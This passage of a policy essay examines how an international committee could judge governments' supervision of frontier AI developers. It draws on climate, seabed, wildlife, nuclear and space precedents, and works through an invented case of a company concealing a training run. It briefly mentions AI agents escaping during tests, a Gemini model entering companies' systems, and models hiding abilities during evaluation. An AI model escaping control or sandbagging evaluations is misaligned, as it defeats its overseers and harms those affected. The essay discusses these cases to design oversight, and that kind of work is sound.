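The committee should ask for the enforcement files, which would show what officials noticed, what they asked next, and whether they ever refused to accept an answer. The number of inspections means little on its own, because one visit at which officials compared the company's spreadsheet with the machines' records is worth more than ten at which they accepted the spreadsheet unchecked. A lack of fines is also ambiguous, since the companies may have obeyed the law or the inspectors may have been idle.

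States should also show who supervised the developers. In paragraph 354 of its 2025 climate opinion, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights said that supervisory bodies must be strong and independent, with enough staff, money and technical skill for the activities they oversee. Monitoring should also lead to investigation and punishment where necessary, and the authorities should be able to order a company to halt unlawful activities. The Court wrote these tests for greenhouse gases, but a committee could apply them to an AI regulator with hardly any changes.

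### Whether few companies mean a stricter standard

The United States has about five frontier developers. Having so few companies to supervise might seem to justify holding its government to a stricter standard than one with thousands of polluters.

There is a good practical case for stationing inspectors permanently at AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long kept resident inspectors at dozens of nuclear power plants. A team of ten at each of five AI companies would need only 50 people. The inspectors would know the staff, the buildings and the normal pattern of work, and could notice a change that an annual visit would miss.

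The legal case relies on paragraphs 350 to 353 of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights' advisory opinion, which call for closer supervision of high-risk companies. The court also held that states should impose stricter obligations on companies whose activities are major sources of emissions. *Advancing Corporate Climate Accountability Post the Inter-American Court Advisory Opinion*, published on EJIL: Talk!, interprets this as support for a higher burden on the largest emitters.

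But the Court based the stricter duty on risk and past contribution, and did not mention the number of companies. Its list of activities that states must supervise includes fossil fuels, cement and industrial farming, which together involve a great many firms. Even the number of large emitters is uncertain. Van Asselt's Völkerrechtsblog article attributes 70% of historical carbon dioxide emissions to 78 companies, while the later book version attributes the same share to 180. A country would have to supervise each dangerous AI laboratory closely, whether it had five or fifty.

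The opinion also has limited force for the countries that matter most, the United States and China. The Court asked all members of the Organization of American States, including the United States, to consider its interpretation. But the United States has never ratified the American Convention on Human Rights, and China is not a member of the organisation. A committee could treat the opinion as good reasoning about risk, but not as a rule that binds either government.

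The main objection is that a state may be able to watch a company without understanding what it is doing. An inspector can see that a developer is testing a model but may not be able to tell whether the test is any good. Most of the people who could tell work for the developers, which can pay far more than a government can. A regulator that oversees only five companies also has few cases to compare, so it may not know what a normal training run looks like.

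A government with few companies to choose from also depends more on each of them. Verfassungsblog points out that many multinationals rival small states in power and resources.

The committee should not accept all of these as excuses. A rich government that understaffs its AI regulator has chosen to know less, and a government that relies on a developer for its own security has usually chosen that too. Gaps in the science are different, because hiring more inspectors will not help if nobody knows how to detect a model that hides an ability during tests.

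A regulator that watches a few companies closely can also overlook the rest. In the CFC-11 affair, China inspected its registered chemical producers often, while unregistered workshops made the banned gas. Chinese regulators could similarly overlook the country's many smaller AI developers.

The argument from small numbers is about half right. A government with five developers has little excuse for not knowing how many chips each one uses, when its large training runs began and whether anyone approved them, so the committee can fairly be strict on these points. It should be more forgiving about predictions of what a new model will do, because having few companies to oversee helps much less with those.

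### An invented case

The following case is invented. A treaty requires a licence for any training run of more than 10²⁶ operations. A company trains a model on 100,000 chips for 90 days without a licence. Each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and the run uses 40% of that capacity on average. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the total is:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ operations

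The run is therefore about three times the threshold. The company reports about 7.8 × 10²⁵, which is a quarter of the true figure and just low enough to need no licence. It says 25,000 of the chips trained the model and the other 75,000 handled customers' requests.

This lie is hard to detect because only the division between training and customer service is false. The number of chips is correct, and so is the electricity bill, because all 100,000 chips were busy. The company owns the data centre, so no cloud provider has separate records.

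The committee considers what would have happened under three governments.

**The deceived government** had a licensing law and a well-staffed authority. Its inspectors made two unannounced visits during the run, counted the chips, and compared the company's job logs with its customer traffic. The company had altered the logs and generated millions of artificial requests to make the traffic match. No regulator had seen this trick before. An employee revealed it a month after the run ended, and the government fined the company and suspended its licences within days.

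**The trusting government** had no licensing law. The company had signed a voluntary promise to report its large training runs and had hired its own auditor. Officials filed the false report without checking it, and they had no legal power to enter the data centre.

**The directing government** wanted the model for its intelligence service. Officials chose the size and dates of the training run, supervised the work and told the company what to report.

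| | Obligation of result: "no unapproved run shall occur" | Obligation to ensure that no unapproved run occurs |
|---|---|---|
| Deceived government | Breach. The run took place, and the quality of the inspections is no defence. | No breach. It made checks that a competent regulator would have made, had no warning, and acted as soon as it knew. |
| Trusting government | Breach. The run took place. | Breach. It had no means of checking the report or stopping the run, although it could have created both. |
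| Directing government | Breach. The run was the state's own act. | Breach. A state cannot have done its best to prevent a run that it ordered. |

A treaty could require a state to prevent prohibited training runs, or only to take reasonable care to prevent them. A government that ordered or ignored a run would be in breach either way, so if almost every case were like that, negotiators could stop arguing over which obligation to choose. The choice changes the result only when a company deceives a careful government, which would be in breach of the first obligation but not the second. A treaty will need such governments to keep inspecting.

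The trusting government's only serious argument is that a licensing law would have made no difference, because the company deceived expert inspectors in the first version. Under paragraph 430, this does not excuse the government, which had to take measures that might have contributed to preventing the run and took none. The company might also have behaved differently if it had expected an inspection.

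If the directing government's orders are classified, the committee may have only a few meeting records and a contract. It can then follow the Corfu Channel judgment and ask what the government knew. Evidence that intelligence officers worked in the data centre throughout the run might not prove that they gave the orders, but it could show that they knew about the run and let it continue, which is enough for a breach of the obligation to ensure.

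The government could also argue that the obligation to ensure covers only what developers do on their own account, and does not stop the state from training models itself. In the Srebrenica case the Court rejected a similar argument, holding that a duty to prevent genocide necessarily implies a ban on committing it. Drafters would still be wise to add an express ban, because a judge might be less willing to read one into a treaty about computing.

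Small changes in the facts could put the deceived government in breach as well. The run performed about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations a day, so it crossed the threshold on day 29. If the employee had come forward on day 20, officials could have stopped the run before it became unlawful, at least under a treaty that counts only completed operations. If they had instead waited until day 60 for a full report, the company would have reached about twice the threshold, and the government's good inspections would not excuse the 40-day delay.

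The verdict would also change if the two visits had been mainly a formality. Suppose the inspectors had met the company's lawyers in a conference room, received a summary and left without looking at a machine. A committee that considered only the law and the number of inspections would miss this and still clear the government, because both would be unchanged.

### Hindsight and deception

The clues look obvious once everyone knows how the company hid the run. When customer traffic tripled in one week, the inspectors may have seen similar jumps at four other companies that had just released popular products. A committee member who reads about the increase afterwards may wonder how the inspectors could have ignored it.

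The committee could reduce this bias by testing its own experts. Its secretariat would give them the papers that officials had on day 30 of the run, mixed with papers from several honest companies and without saying which was which. If the experts could not pick out the disguised run, it would be unfair to call the inspectors careless. Drafters could also put the principle into the treaty:

> The committee shall judge a party's measures by the information the party had or could reasonably have obtained at the time, and by the detection methods then available.

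The words "could reasonably have obtained" are there for the trusting government, which had almost no information because it had never asked for any.

Sympathy can mislead a committee as much as hindsight can. A government is in a sense a victim when one of its companies lies to it. But nearly every hidden training run involves a lie, so if the lie alone excused the government, the obligation to ensure would almost never apply. Governments inspect companies because some will lie. The committee should ask where officials relied on the company's word and whether they could have checked it. The deceived government checked the logs against a second source, which the company had also falsified, while the trusting government had only the company's report.

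The opposite mistake is to blame a government for missing something that no regulator could have found. A committee might be tempted to do this after a serious accident, when other states want someone held responsible. Blaming the government in such a case would turn the obligation to ensure into an obligation of result, a change no party agreed to. It would also give governments less reason to inspect, since good inspections would no longer protect them from blame.

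In this field, however, tricks do not stay undetectable for long. Training makes all the chips in a run exchange data constantly, while answering customers' requests requires much less traffic between them. No regulator in the hypothetical case had thought of measuring that traffic, but any regulator could do so afterward. Due diligence becomes more demanding as technical knowledge improves, so a second government that missed the same trick a year later might not be excused as the first was.

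This is fair only if the second government knows about the trick. Soon after the case ends, the committee should send national regulators a technical account of how the company hid the run and which measurements would have exposed it. The committee would have to keep some details confidential, since the same account would help another company hide a run.

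## Which consequences reach the company, and who pays for harm

If the committee finds that a government without an AI law let a company train an unapproved model, it must choose a consequence. The committee can act only on the government, but the company has the model and may already be training the next one. A consequence is therefore useful only if it gives the company a reason to change its conduct or gives the government a reason to make the company change.

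| Consequence | Effect on the government | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|
| Advice and aid | More staff, training or money | Better inspectors, if the government uses them |
| Published finding | Embarrassment | Little, unless customers, insurers or lenders react |
| Loss of a vote in the treaty's meetings | Less influence | None |
| Loss of a treaty right that companies use | Complaints from its own industry | Delays or lost sales, even for companies that obeyed the rules |
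| Trade measures | Complaints and lost tax revenue | Lost customers or supplies, again including the innocent |
| Duty to undo or pay for the damage | A bill | A bill, if the government can pass it on |

### Aid and publicity

Aid works when a government wants to supervise its companies but cannot. After an audit of the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, the UN's civil aviation agency sent its own staff and experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States to train people there. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) suggests a similar service for AI, in which an international body would inspect companies at a government's request and the government would keep the power to punish them. A small country that hosts a large data centre could then supervise its tenants without first building its own agency.

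The United States could hire the same experts without help. If it has not done so because it fears falling behind China, training more inspectors will not remove that fear. Financial aid would also reward a rich government for neglecting its duty. Such a government might benefit more from reliable evidence that its rival's developers face the same limits. A committee could supply that evidence by inspecting both countries.

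Publishing a finding takes the committee little effort, but the finding names a government, and a company's customers may never hear of it. Publicity has more effect when businesses act on it. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, publishes lists of countries with weak controls, and banks treat customers in those countries as riskier. Trager and colleagues report that 76% of countries complied with its recommendations in 2022, up from 36% in 2012, though they accept that the fall in money laundering is hard to measure. An AI committee could prompt a similar reaction from businesses by stating exactly which checks a regulator had failed to make. A hospital or an insurer could then ask its AI supplier for proof that someone else had made them.

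### Losing access to carbon trading

Few developers would care if their government lost its vote at a treaty meeting. A suspension affects companies when it removes something they use, as Bulgaria's did under the Kyoto Protocol. The protocol let governments and companies trade emission credits, on condition that the government had a reliable system for estimating the country's emissions. International experts questioned Bulgaria's system in March 2010. On 28 June the protocol's enforcement branch declared Bulgaria in non-compliance and excluded it from the credit markets, according to UNFCCC's *Informal information note by the secretariat* (2011). The decision did not depend on whether Bulgaria was on course to meet its emissions target.

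Tsolova (2010) reported in *Bulgaria suspended from U.N. Kyoto carbon trade* that the government had hoped to sell surplus national allowances that year for more than 400 million euros. Private firms lost too, because Bulgarian factories and power companies could still agree deals in the EU's carbon market but could not move allowances into or out of the national register, which hampered trades for immediate delivery. When the branch suspended Greece in 2008, Greek companies kept trading in that market because the EU had not yet linked it to Kyoto's. The same treaty penalty therefore affected companies differently depending on how their market worked.

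Officials had caused the shortfall, so the companies could only press the government to correct it. The branch found Bulgaria's first repair plan incomplete because it did not analyse what had gone wrong. The branch restored Bulgaria's rights on 4 February 2011, just over seven months after suspending them. The lost income probably helped bring this about, but improving a set of statistics is also much easier than restraining a leading AI company.

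The suspension had two exceptions. Bulgaria could still acquire credits forwarded by a developing country that hosted a project, and it could still transfer credits that had gone through a special international verification procedure. A company with that proof did not depend on its government's record. Negotiators could build a similar exception for independently verified models into an AI treaty. Suppose the parties agree to accept each other's safety approvals, so that a model approved in Britain can go on sale in Japan without further tests. They could then make that privilege conditional:

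> If a party has not corrected a shortfall by the date the committee sets, the other parties shall stop accepting its safety approvals for new models. A developer from that party may still release a new model in the other parties' markets once a laboratory chosen by the secretariat has tested it.

If British regulators were careless, this clause would delay Google DeepMind's model and the company would lose some weeks of sales, but it could end the delay by passing an independent test. Customers in other countries would still get the model, but later.

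### Trade suspensions in wildlife

CITES, the convention on international trade in endangered species, has used trade measures for decades. It covers about 40,900 species, and parties control trade in them through permits from national authorities (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Summary report, 3–8 February 2025*, 2025). If a government neglects its duties, the convention's Standing Committee can recommend that other parties stop trading with it.

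In March 2023 the CITES secretariat, on the committee's instructions, recommended suspending all commercial trade with Mexico in listed species. Mexican fishermen were illegally catching totoaba, a large fish sold for traditional medicine in Asia, and their nets were drowning the vaquita, a porpoise with no more than ten left. Mexico had submitted a plan to stop the fishing, but CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023) found that it lacked clear deadlines and milestones.

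The measure hit lawful exporters and hardly touched the totoaba fishermen, whose business was already illegal. *Mexico just got slapped with rare sanctions* (Maron, 2023) listed live lizards, tarantulas, reptile skins and feathers among Mexico's exports, and explained that most countries would stop treating Mexican export papers as valid. Makers of exotic leather boots in the state of Guanajuato had containers stopped, according to *CITES lifts restrictions that would affect exotic boots* (2023).

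Courthouse News pointed out that these exports earn Mexico very little compared with cars and computers. Even so, a high-level Mexican delegation arrived in Geneva on the day of the announcement and stayed until 30 March. Mexico sent a new plan on 7 April, and the secretariat withdrew its recommendation on 13 April, after 17 days (CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2023)). The suspension quickly led to a better plan, but its withdrawal was not evidence of fewer nets in the water, because the secretariat had made only the plan a condition for lifting it.

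A broad trade measure against the United States would work similarly. If OpenAI skipped an approval and other countries stopped accepting American models, Anthropic would lose foreign customers even though it had done nothing wrong. It would have a strong reason to demand that the US government supervise OpenAI properly, but it might equally ask the government to retaliate against the countries that had shut it out.

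Governments are much less willing to suspend trade in something they need. Between 2004 and 2023, Cambodia exported more than 300,000 live long-tailed macaques, many of them to American laboratories (Mongabay, *CITES secretariat urges suspension of Cambodian long-tailed macaque trade*, 2025). Cambodia certified them as bred in captivity, but a CITES scientific committee thought the farms' reported birth rates were too high to achieve regularly. It suspected that some farms were restocking with wild monkeys.

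In February 2025, Japan, China, Canada and the United States opposed a proposal before the CITES Standing Committee to suspend Cambodian monkey exports (Mongabay, *CITES rejects proposed suspension of Cambodian monkey exports*, 2025). All four import macaques for medical research. Japan made the fair procedural point that the scientific committee had never formally recommended a suspension. Canada was more open about its interest, saying that Canadian laboratories bought macaques from a Cambodian supplier and that it was confident those animals were captive-bred. The Standing Committee gave Cambodia until November 2025.

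The secretariat reported in October 2026 that Cambodia had made little progress and that it still could not "confirm or rule out" fraud or corruption (Flynn, 2026, *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade*). The case was due to return to the Standing Committee that November. Importing countries could easily do without Mexican tarantulas for 17 days, but Cambodia's customers kept buying monkeys for well over a year after scientists raised the alarm.

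### Undoing the damage under the Basel Convention

The 1989 Basel Convention on hazardous waste has a remedy that deals with the harm itself. If a shipment is illegal because of the exporter's or waste producer's conduct, Article 9 requires the exporting state to ensure that one of them takes the waste back, or to take it back itself if necessary. The state has 30 days from learning of the illegal shipment, unless the countries involved agree on another period. If returning the waste is impracticable, the state must ensure that it is disposed of properly elsewhere.

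The words "by itself" make this duty much harder to escape than the seabed duty to ensure. A sponsoring state can argue that it did its utmost and the company disobeyed, but under Article 9, if the company refuses, the government must do the work itself.

A state needs a domestic law that lets it give a company orders and recover the cost of remedying harm. In 2013 and 2014 a private Canadian company sent the Philippines 103 containers labelled as plastic for recycling, many of which held household rubbish, including used nappies. Canada at first treated the matter as a private commercial dispute and said it had no legal power to make the company take the waste back. It retrieved the 69 remaining containers in 2019, after President Rodrigo Duterte had threatened to dump them in Canadian waters, and Canadian taxpayers paid about C$1.1 million for the work.

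An AI treaty could use the same two steps for an accident like the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. The home state would have to ensure that the developer shut the agents down, told the victims what the agents had accessed and helped repair the damage. If the developer failed to act, the government would have to do the work itself and bill the developer, so it would need technical staff who could do the job. A thirty-day deadline would be far too long, but 24 hours might be realistic for the shutdown.

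The rule works badly once a developer has published a model's weights, because nobody can collect all the copies. The treaty could still require the equivalent of safe disposal elsewhere, such as removing the model from large hosting sites and helping other governments defend against it.

### Certifying governments

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies. To win a certificate, a country would have to adopt the organisation's standards in law and show that it could enforce them. One version of the standards would require three kinds of licence:

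- for models trained with more than about 10²⁴ operations;
- for companies that use more than a certain amount of computing power;
- for data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.

The data centres would have to refuse unlicensed customers. National regulators would inspect the companies and protect their technical secrets, while the organisation assessed the regulators. It would assess both the laws and their results, much as the Financial Action Task Force does.

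Certified countries would then refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to export chips to those countries. Civil aviation offers a precedent, in which airlines can lose passengers because their government failed an assessment. The US aviation authority assesses whether foreign governments meet international safety standards, and if one does not, it can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

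When a treaty depends on sanctions, each country would like others to bear the cost of imposing them. In the most original part of their design, Trager and colleagues suggest that a country should lose its own certificate if its law lacks the trade restrictions on uncertified countries. Japan, for example, could not keep buying from an uncertified country without risking its own access to every certified market. Enforcement would be the default, and countries would have to organise to avoid it.

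Under the proposed import rule, a developer's access to foreign customers would depend on where it trains, because any AI used to make a product would have to come from a certified jurisdiction. An American company could therefore keep its foreign customers by training in a certified country, even if the United States had no certificate. The company would have to accept supervision to gain this access.

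The import rule is too broad. A German engineer might use an American model to write part of a car's software, and customs officers could not detect this by inspecting the car. Models now contribute to a great many ordinary products, though in 2023 one could perhaps still imagine goods that depended on AI as a separate category. A ban on selling access to the uncertified model would be easier to enforce.

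Trager and colleagues argue that such restrictions appear compatible with trade law, because the main agreements allow measures for safety and national security if they are not arbitrary or disguised protectionism. A certificate from an international body, based on published standards, would help show that a restriction meets these conditions. One country's ban on a rival's models would be more suspect.

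### Making chips conditional

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes putting pressure on countries by limiting their access to AI chips. His Secure Chips Agreement is modelled on Article III of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which restricts exports of nuclear material to countries that do not accept international safeguards. A country could import large numbers of the most advanced chips only if an international agency had found that it regulated frontier AI properly. A country that lost access could regain it by improving its rules.

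Belfield would build the system in four phases:

1. Each advanced chip gets a unique identity, and a registry tracks its owner. Reports from just six companies, including Nvidia and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, would be enough to begin.
2. Sellers keep a record of who is responsible for each chip, and auditors check a random sample.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips. These could confirm a chip's location, limit how many chips work together, or stop a chip that lacks current authorisation.
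4. Participating countries withhold chips from states that do not meet the agency's standards.

Losing access to new chips affects developers more directly than any other consequence, because a company without them falls behind. Each government could also refuse to let a disobedient company in its own country accumulate chips. The agreement would not restrict ordinary electronics. Belfield estimates that the most advanced AI chips make up less than one in 400,000 of all chips.

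He argues that stockpiling chips would not defeat the system, since each generation soon goes out of date. Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's growth supports this. A seventeenfold increase in two years is roughly fourfold each year, so a developer that got no new chips for a year would end it with about a quarter of the computing capacity it would otherwise have had. But it could still train with the chips it already owned, and a government that wanted one particular model might accept that loss.

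Belfield accepts that a chip ban would encourage smuggling, more efficient training methods and rival chip industries. When he wrote, he thought the countries under export controls were years if not decades from self-sufficiency. Huawei already supplies Chinese developers with AI chips, though it makes far fewer than Nvidia, so a ban would slow China's companies but not stop them. Importers such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia might also resent a system in which a few allies decided who could buy chips. Belfield replies that American export controls already restrict sales worldwide, and that his agreement would at least give countries a way to get the restrictions lifted.

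### When the offender is the main supplier

Both designs are strongest against a country that buys chips and sells few models, such as a Gulf state with a large data centre. They are much weaker against the United States, which is home to Nvidia and the leading developers.

Belfield's agreement needs the cooperation of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. If the United States broke it, the other four could in theory refuse to make its chips or supply the equipment for making them. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures Nvidia's best processors, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them. But Belfield attributes these countries' support for the existing controls to their alliance with the United States and their shared worries about China, and neither reason would lead them to punish the United States. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States,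 so it would be taking an enormous risk if it cut off chips over a missed safety test.

An import ban would have the same difficulty as the suspension of Cambodia's monkey exports. European hospitals, banks and software firms would lose models they use every day, and they would complain to their governments at once. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left their system, others might follow until only a weaker version survived, if any did. Requiring every member to enforce the rules deters small members from cheating, but when the violator is the members' largest supplier, it forces them to choose between that supplier and the treaty.

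Parties could ban a Chinese company from selling its services in their markets, but this would remove only part of its influence and might cost it little revenue. Chinese companies publish many of their models' weights, and foreign users would keep the copies they had already downloaded.

A narrower measure against a main supplier is more likely, because the countries imposing it lose less. Parties could let existing American models stay on the market and delay only new ones until an independent laboratory had tested them. They could also keep untested models out of government contracts, which would not require private customers to agree. These steps would put real commercial pressure on OpenAI or Google, since each wants its newest model in use before its rivals'. They would not stop either company from training its next model in the United States, and no coalition without the United States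 has a good way to prevent that training.

### Losses that nobody has to cover

Trade measures might prevent further accidents, but they do not compensate for harm already done. Under the 2011 opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, a company that damages the seabed must pay for the actual damage, and its sponsoring state must also pay in the circumstances set out in paragraphs 172 to 209.

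The state is liable only if claimants prove that its own failure to supervise the company caused the damage. A state that took all the necessary measures owes nothing, even if the company has gone bankrupt. The Chamber rejected strict liability (liability without fault) and some governments' argument that the state should cover whatever the company could not pay. If the company has paid in full, the state owes nothing.

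Suppose an AI developer's agents escape from a test and do $10 billion of damage in other countries. The developer can pay $3 billion from its insurance and assets. Under the seabed rules, a careful home state owes nothing, so the victims bear the remaining $7 billion. They may bear it even if the state was careless. If the state never inspected the company, for example, the victims have to prove that an inspection would have prevented the escape, and the company's engineers may be the only people who know whether it would have.

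A careless state can be found in breach even if more effort would have been useless, but it may not have to pay compensation. In the Srebrenica case, the International Court of Justice awarded no compensation because Bosnia had not proved that Serbian efforts would have averted the massacre.

Anton, Makgill and Payne (2011), in *Seabed Mining*, identify three situations in which victims go unpaid. The company and the state may both have behaved properly. The company may be at fault but insolvent, or its assets may be out of reach. Or the state may have been careless, but not in a way that caused the harm. All three had been counsel for a conservation organisation in the case, and they found the result less generous than the International Law Commission's principles on hazardous activities. Under those principles, states should make sure that "additional financial resources" are available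 when a company's payments fall short. However, the principles are not binding, and a state might satisfy them with an industry fund instead of its own money.

The Chamber suggested that the International Seabed Authority could set up a trust fund for losses not otherwise covered. Anton and colleagues noted that this leaves open who would pay into the fund.

The opinion was firmer about a state's direct obligations, such as ensuring that victims can claim compensation in its courts. A state that breaches one cannot use the seabed treaty's exemption for careful states, though claimants must still prove that the breach caused their loss. An AI treaty could build on this rule by requiring each party to make its developers carry insurance. If a government failed to do so and a developer could not pay, victims could easily show how much they had lost through the government's failure. In the example,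 if the treaty required $8 billion of cover and the developer had only $3 billion, that failure would account for $5 billion of the loss.

### Strict liability, insurance and a levy

By contrast, the 1972 Space Liability Convention makes a launching state "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the Earth's surface or to aircraft in flight. The state is liable however careful it was, there is no upper limit, and the rule covers private satellites as well as public ones. Fault matters only for damage elsewhere, such as a collision in orbit. The victim's government can claim from the launching state without first suing the company.

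The best-known claim involved a government satellite, the Soviet Kosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor and scattered radioactive debris when it broke up over northern Canada in 1978. Canada claimed about C$6 million for the clean-up and accepted C$3 million in 1981. Strict liability meant that Canada did not have to argue about how well Soviet engineers had built the satellite, but it did not guarantee full payment.

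The five results below use the same $10 billion accident. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Rule | Developer | Home state | Fund | Victims' uncovered loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seabed rules, careful state | 3 | 0 | None | 7 |
| Seabed rules, careless state, no proof of causation | 3 | 0 | None | 7 |
| Seabed rules, careless state, causation proved | 3 | 7 | None | 0 |
| Strict state liability, as for satellites | 3, if the state recovers it | 7 | None | 0 |
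| Seabed rules with a $5 billion fund, careful state | 3 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

Strict liability is best for victims, but it suits satellites better than AI models. A falling satellite causes damage directly, while a model may cause harm because a criminal in a third country uses it to commit fraud. Few governments would agree to pay for every such crime. The Space Liability Convention also defines damage as death, injury, harm to health and loss of property, which might not include the theft of health statistics. The drafters of an AI version would have to limit it to particular accidents, such as agents escaping from a developer's own tests, and decide whether the cost of repairing computer systems counts as damage.

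If the government pays from taxes, strict liability may also leave the company's conduct unchanged. American space law addresses this by requiring launch companies to buy insurance for the largest loss that regulators consider probable, up to $500 million for claims by outsiders. The government can cover some losses above that amount if Congress votes the money. If insurance were compulsory for AI developers, they would have to satisfy an underwriter as well as a regulator, and careless developers should pay higher premiums. But insurers have little experience of accidents caused by AI agents, so they may charge every developer the same high price or refuse to cover the worst cases.

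A levy could fill some of the gap. Companies that receive large amounts of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea pay into an international fund, which compensates victims of tanker spills when the shipowner's insurance is not enough. Governments report how much oil each company received, and the companies pay the fund directly. An AI levy could be based on computing capacity. Epoch AI's median estimates for the five big American developers add up to about 6.1 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. A charge of $100 a year per H100 equivalent would raise about $610 million. OpenAI would pay $174 million of that, or about a third of one percent of its computing commitment for 2026.

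At that rate a $5 billion fund would take about eight years to fill, which is too slow. American nuclear operators use a faster method. Each buys its own insurance, and if an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all of them must contribute, however well they ran their own plants. Five AI developers could each promise up to $1 billion in the same way, and the money would be available from the first day. Anthropic would then have a financial interest in how safely OpenAI ran its tests. The arrangement would be unfair to a careful company unless contributions depended partly on inspection results, and it would work poorly if one accident damaged several developers at once. It would also need support in American law, since none of the five would have to pay into a fund that the United States had not joined.

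## Dealing with the company directly

A committee that can only address governments can influence a company only indirectly, through an import ban or a chip shortage that may eventually change what the company does. An international body could also deal with developers directly. There are four ways to do this, all of which already exist, two of them for AI.

| Arrangement | Working example | What the company owes | What can happen to it |
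|---|---|---|---|
| The company speaks in a case about its state | EU cases on state aid | Nothing | The state may have to collect money from it |
| The company signs commitments beside states | Paris Declaration on AI | A political promise | Bad publicity |
| The company has a contract with an international authority | Deep-sea mining | Reports and access for inspectors | A fine, or loss of the contract |
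| A supranational regulator supervises the company | EU AI Act | Documents, access to models and safety measures | A fine, or recall of its model |

### A hearing in the state's case

When the European Commission suspects a government of unlawfully subsidising a company, it brings the case against the government and invites the company to comment. In 2014 it opened a case about Apple's tax arrangements in Ireland. Apple submitted its own comments, and in 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from the company. Ireland and Apple challenged the order in court and finally lost in 2024.

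An AI compliance committee could do much the same without any power over companies. It could send the developer its draft account of a training run, ask for corrections and question its engineers, while judging only the government. This would help when a ministry does not understand the logs it passes on.

The Apple case also shows the limits of a hearing. Ireland did not want the money, so the company and the government gave the Commission two versions of the same defence. A committee that invited OpenAI to sit beside the US government might also hear much the same defence twice. A developer that wants to speak should therefore have to answer questions too, and its home state should punish false answers as it would lies to a national regulator.

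### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris at which governments and AI companies signed a joint declaration. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments, ten companies and four civil society groups. A day later Government.nl listed nine governments, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch version also adds "verification" to the matters that need quick results. A treaty has an official depositary to settle which text and signatures count, but the declaration names none.

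OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Hugging Face signed the Paris Call. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that Google, Meta and China did not. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussions, but the United States did not sign either. Google's absence matters because it has had the same kind of accident as OpenAI and Anthropic. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, reports that Google admitted in September that a Gemini model had got into three real companies' systems during a security test.

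The developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks. They also promised mechanisms for shutting down models "within their control", including during training and internal use. The shutdown promise is the most useful one in the declaration, because the AI Act and China's rules barely cover models that a company trains and uses only internally. But the declaration does not specify who decides when to shut a model down.

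Other promises are weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which requires little of a company that has no such practices. All the signatories commit to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, but this adds little for an American company at federal level, where no binding standard for frontier models exists.

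Governments recognised that legal frameworks need to clarify who is accountable for large-scale damage, "including where harm crosses borders", both to protect the people affected and to give AI companies legal certainty. The text does not say that a developer's home state will pay. Governments also promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and agreed with the companies to explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help.

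The French group CeSIA complained that the declaration is too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Without such limits, a developer could build a shutdown switch and never be required to use it. Scott (2026), in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, adds that nobody has explained how the commitments will be enforced.

The criticism is right about enforcement, but the declaration could still serve as evidence. A developer that has publicly promised a shutdown mechanism cannot easily tell a committee that one is impractical. Its government would also struggle to explain why it had never asked to see the mechanism work.

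Companies can also choose the declaration that suits them. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Google joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Microsoft in signing the Dumfries House Principles, ten commitments that a British foundation drafted after King Charles brought the parties together. Including the White House accord of September, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed three sets of voluntary promises in about ten weeks, none of which allows an outsider to penalise them.

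### Contracts on the seabed

To explore the international seabed, a company needs a sponsoring state and a 15-year contract with the International Seabed Authority. The company must send the Authority a report within 90 days of the end of each calendar year and let inspectors aboard its ships. The Authority can therefore question a company without going through its sponsor, as it did in its inquiry into The Metals Company's subsidiary NORI.

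Under Annex III of the law of the sea convention, the Authority can fine a company for most violations, in proportion to their seriousness. It can suspend or end a contract if the company has ignored warnings and committed "serious, persistent and wilful" violations, or has disobeyed a tribunal's final decision. These penalties take effect only after the company has had a chance to use its legal remedies, but an emergency order to prevent serious harm to the marine environment applies at once. The Authority appears never to have fined a company or ended a contract as a punishment.

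Drafters of an AI treaty should copy the emergency order but not the conditions for ending a contract. A single unapproved training run could be dangerous without being a persistent violation, and the developer could finish it while appealing.

The harder problem is giving developers a reason to sign. Seabed mining companies have one because the convention recognises no title to seabed minerals except through the Authority, which can offer a company exclusive rights to an area. An AI body would own nothing that OpenAI needs, so governments would have to attach benefits to the contract, such as easier access to foreign markets or chips. Even the offer of exclusive seabed rights did not stop The Metals Company from applying to American regulators instead.

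A contract could bind an American developer even if the United States never joined a treaty. The parties could agree to send disputes to commercial arbitration, as they can for some disputes over seabed contracts. Under the 1958 New York Convention, courts in more than 170 countries, including the United States and China, enforce foreign arbitration awards. A court can refuse if an award conflicts with public policy, and the US government could forbid the company to hand over its records. Still, a developer would find it harder to abandon an enforceable contract than the Paris Declaration.

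### Fines from Brussels

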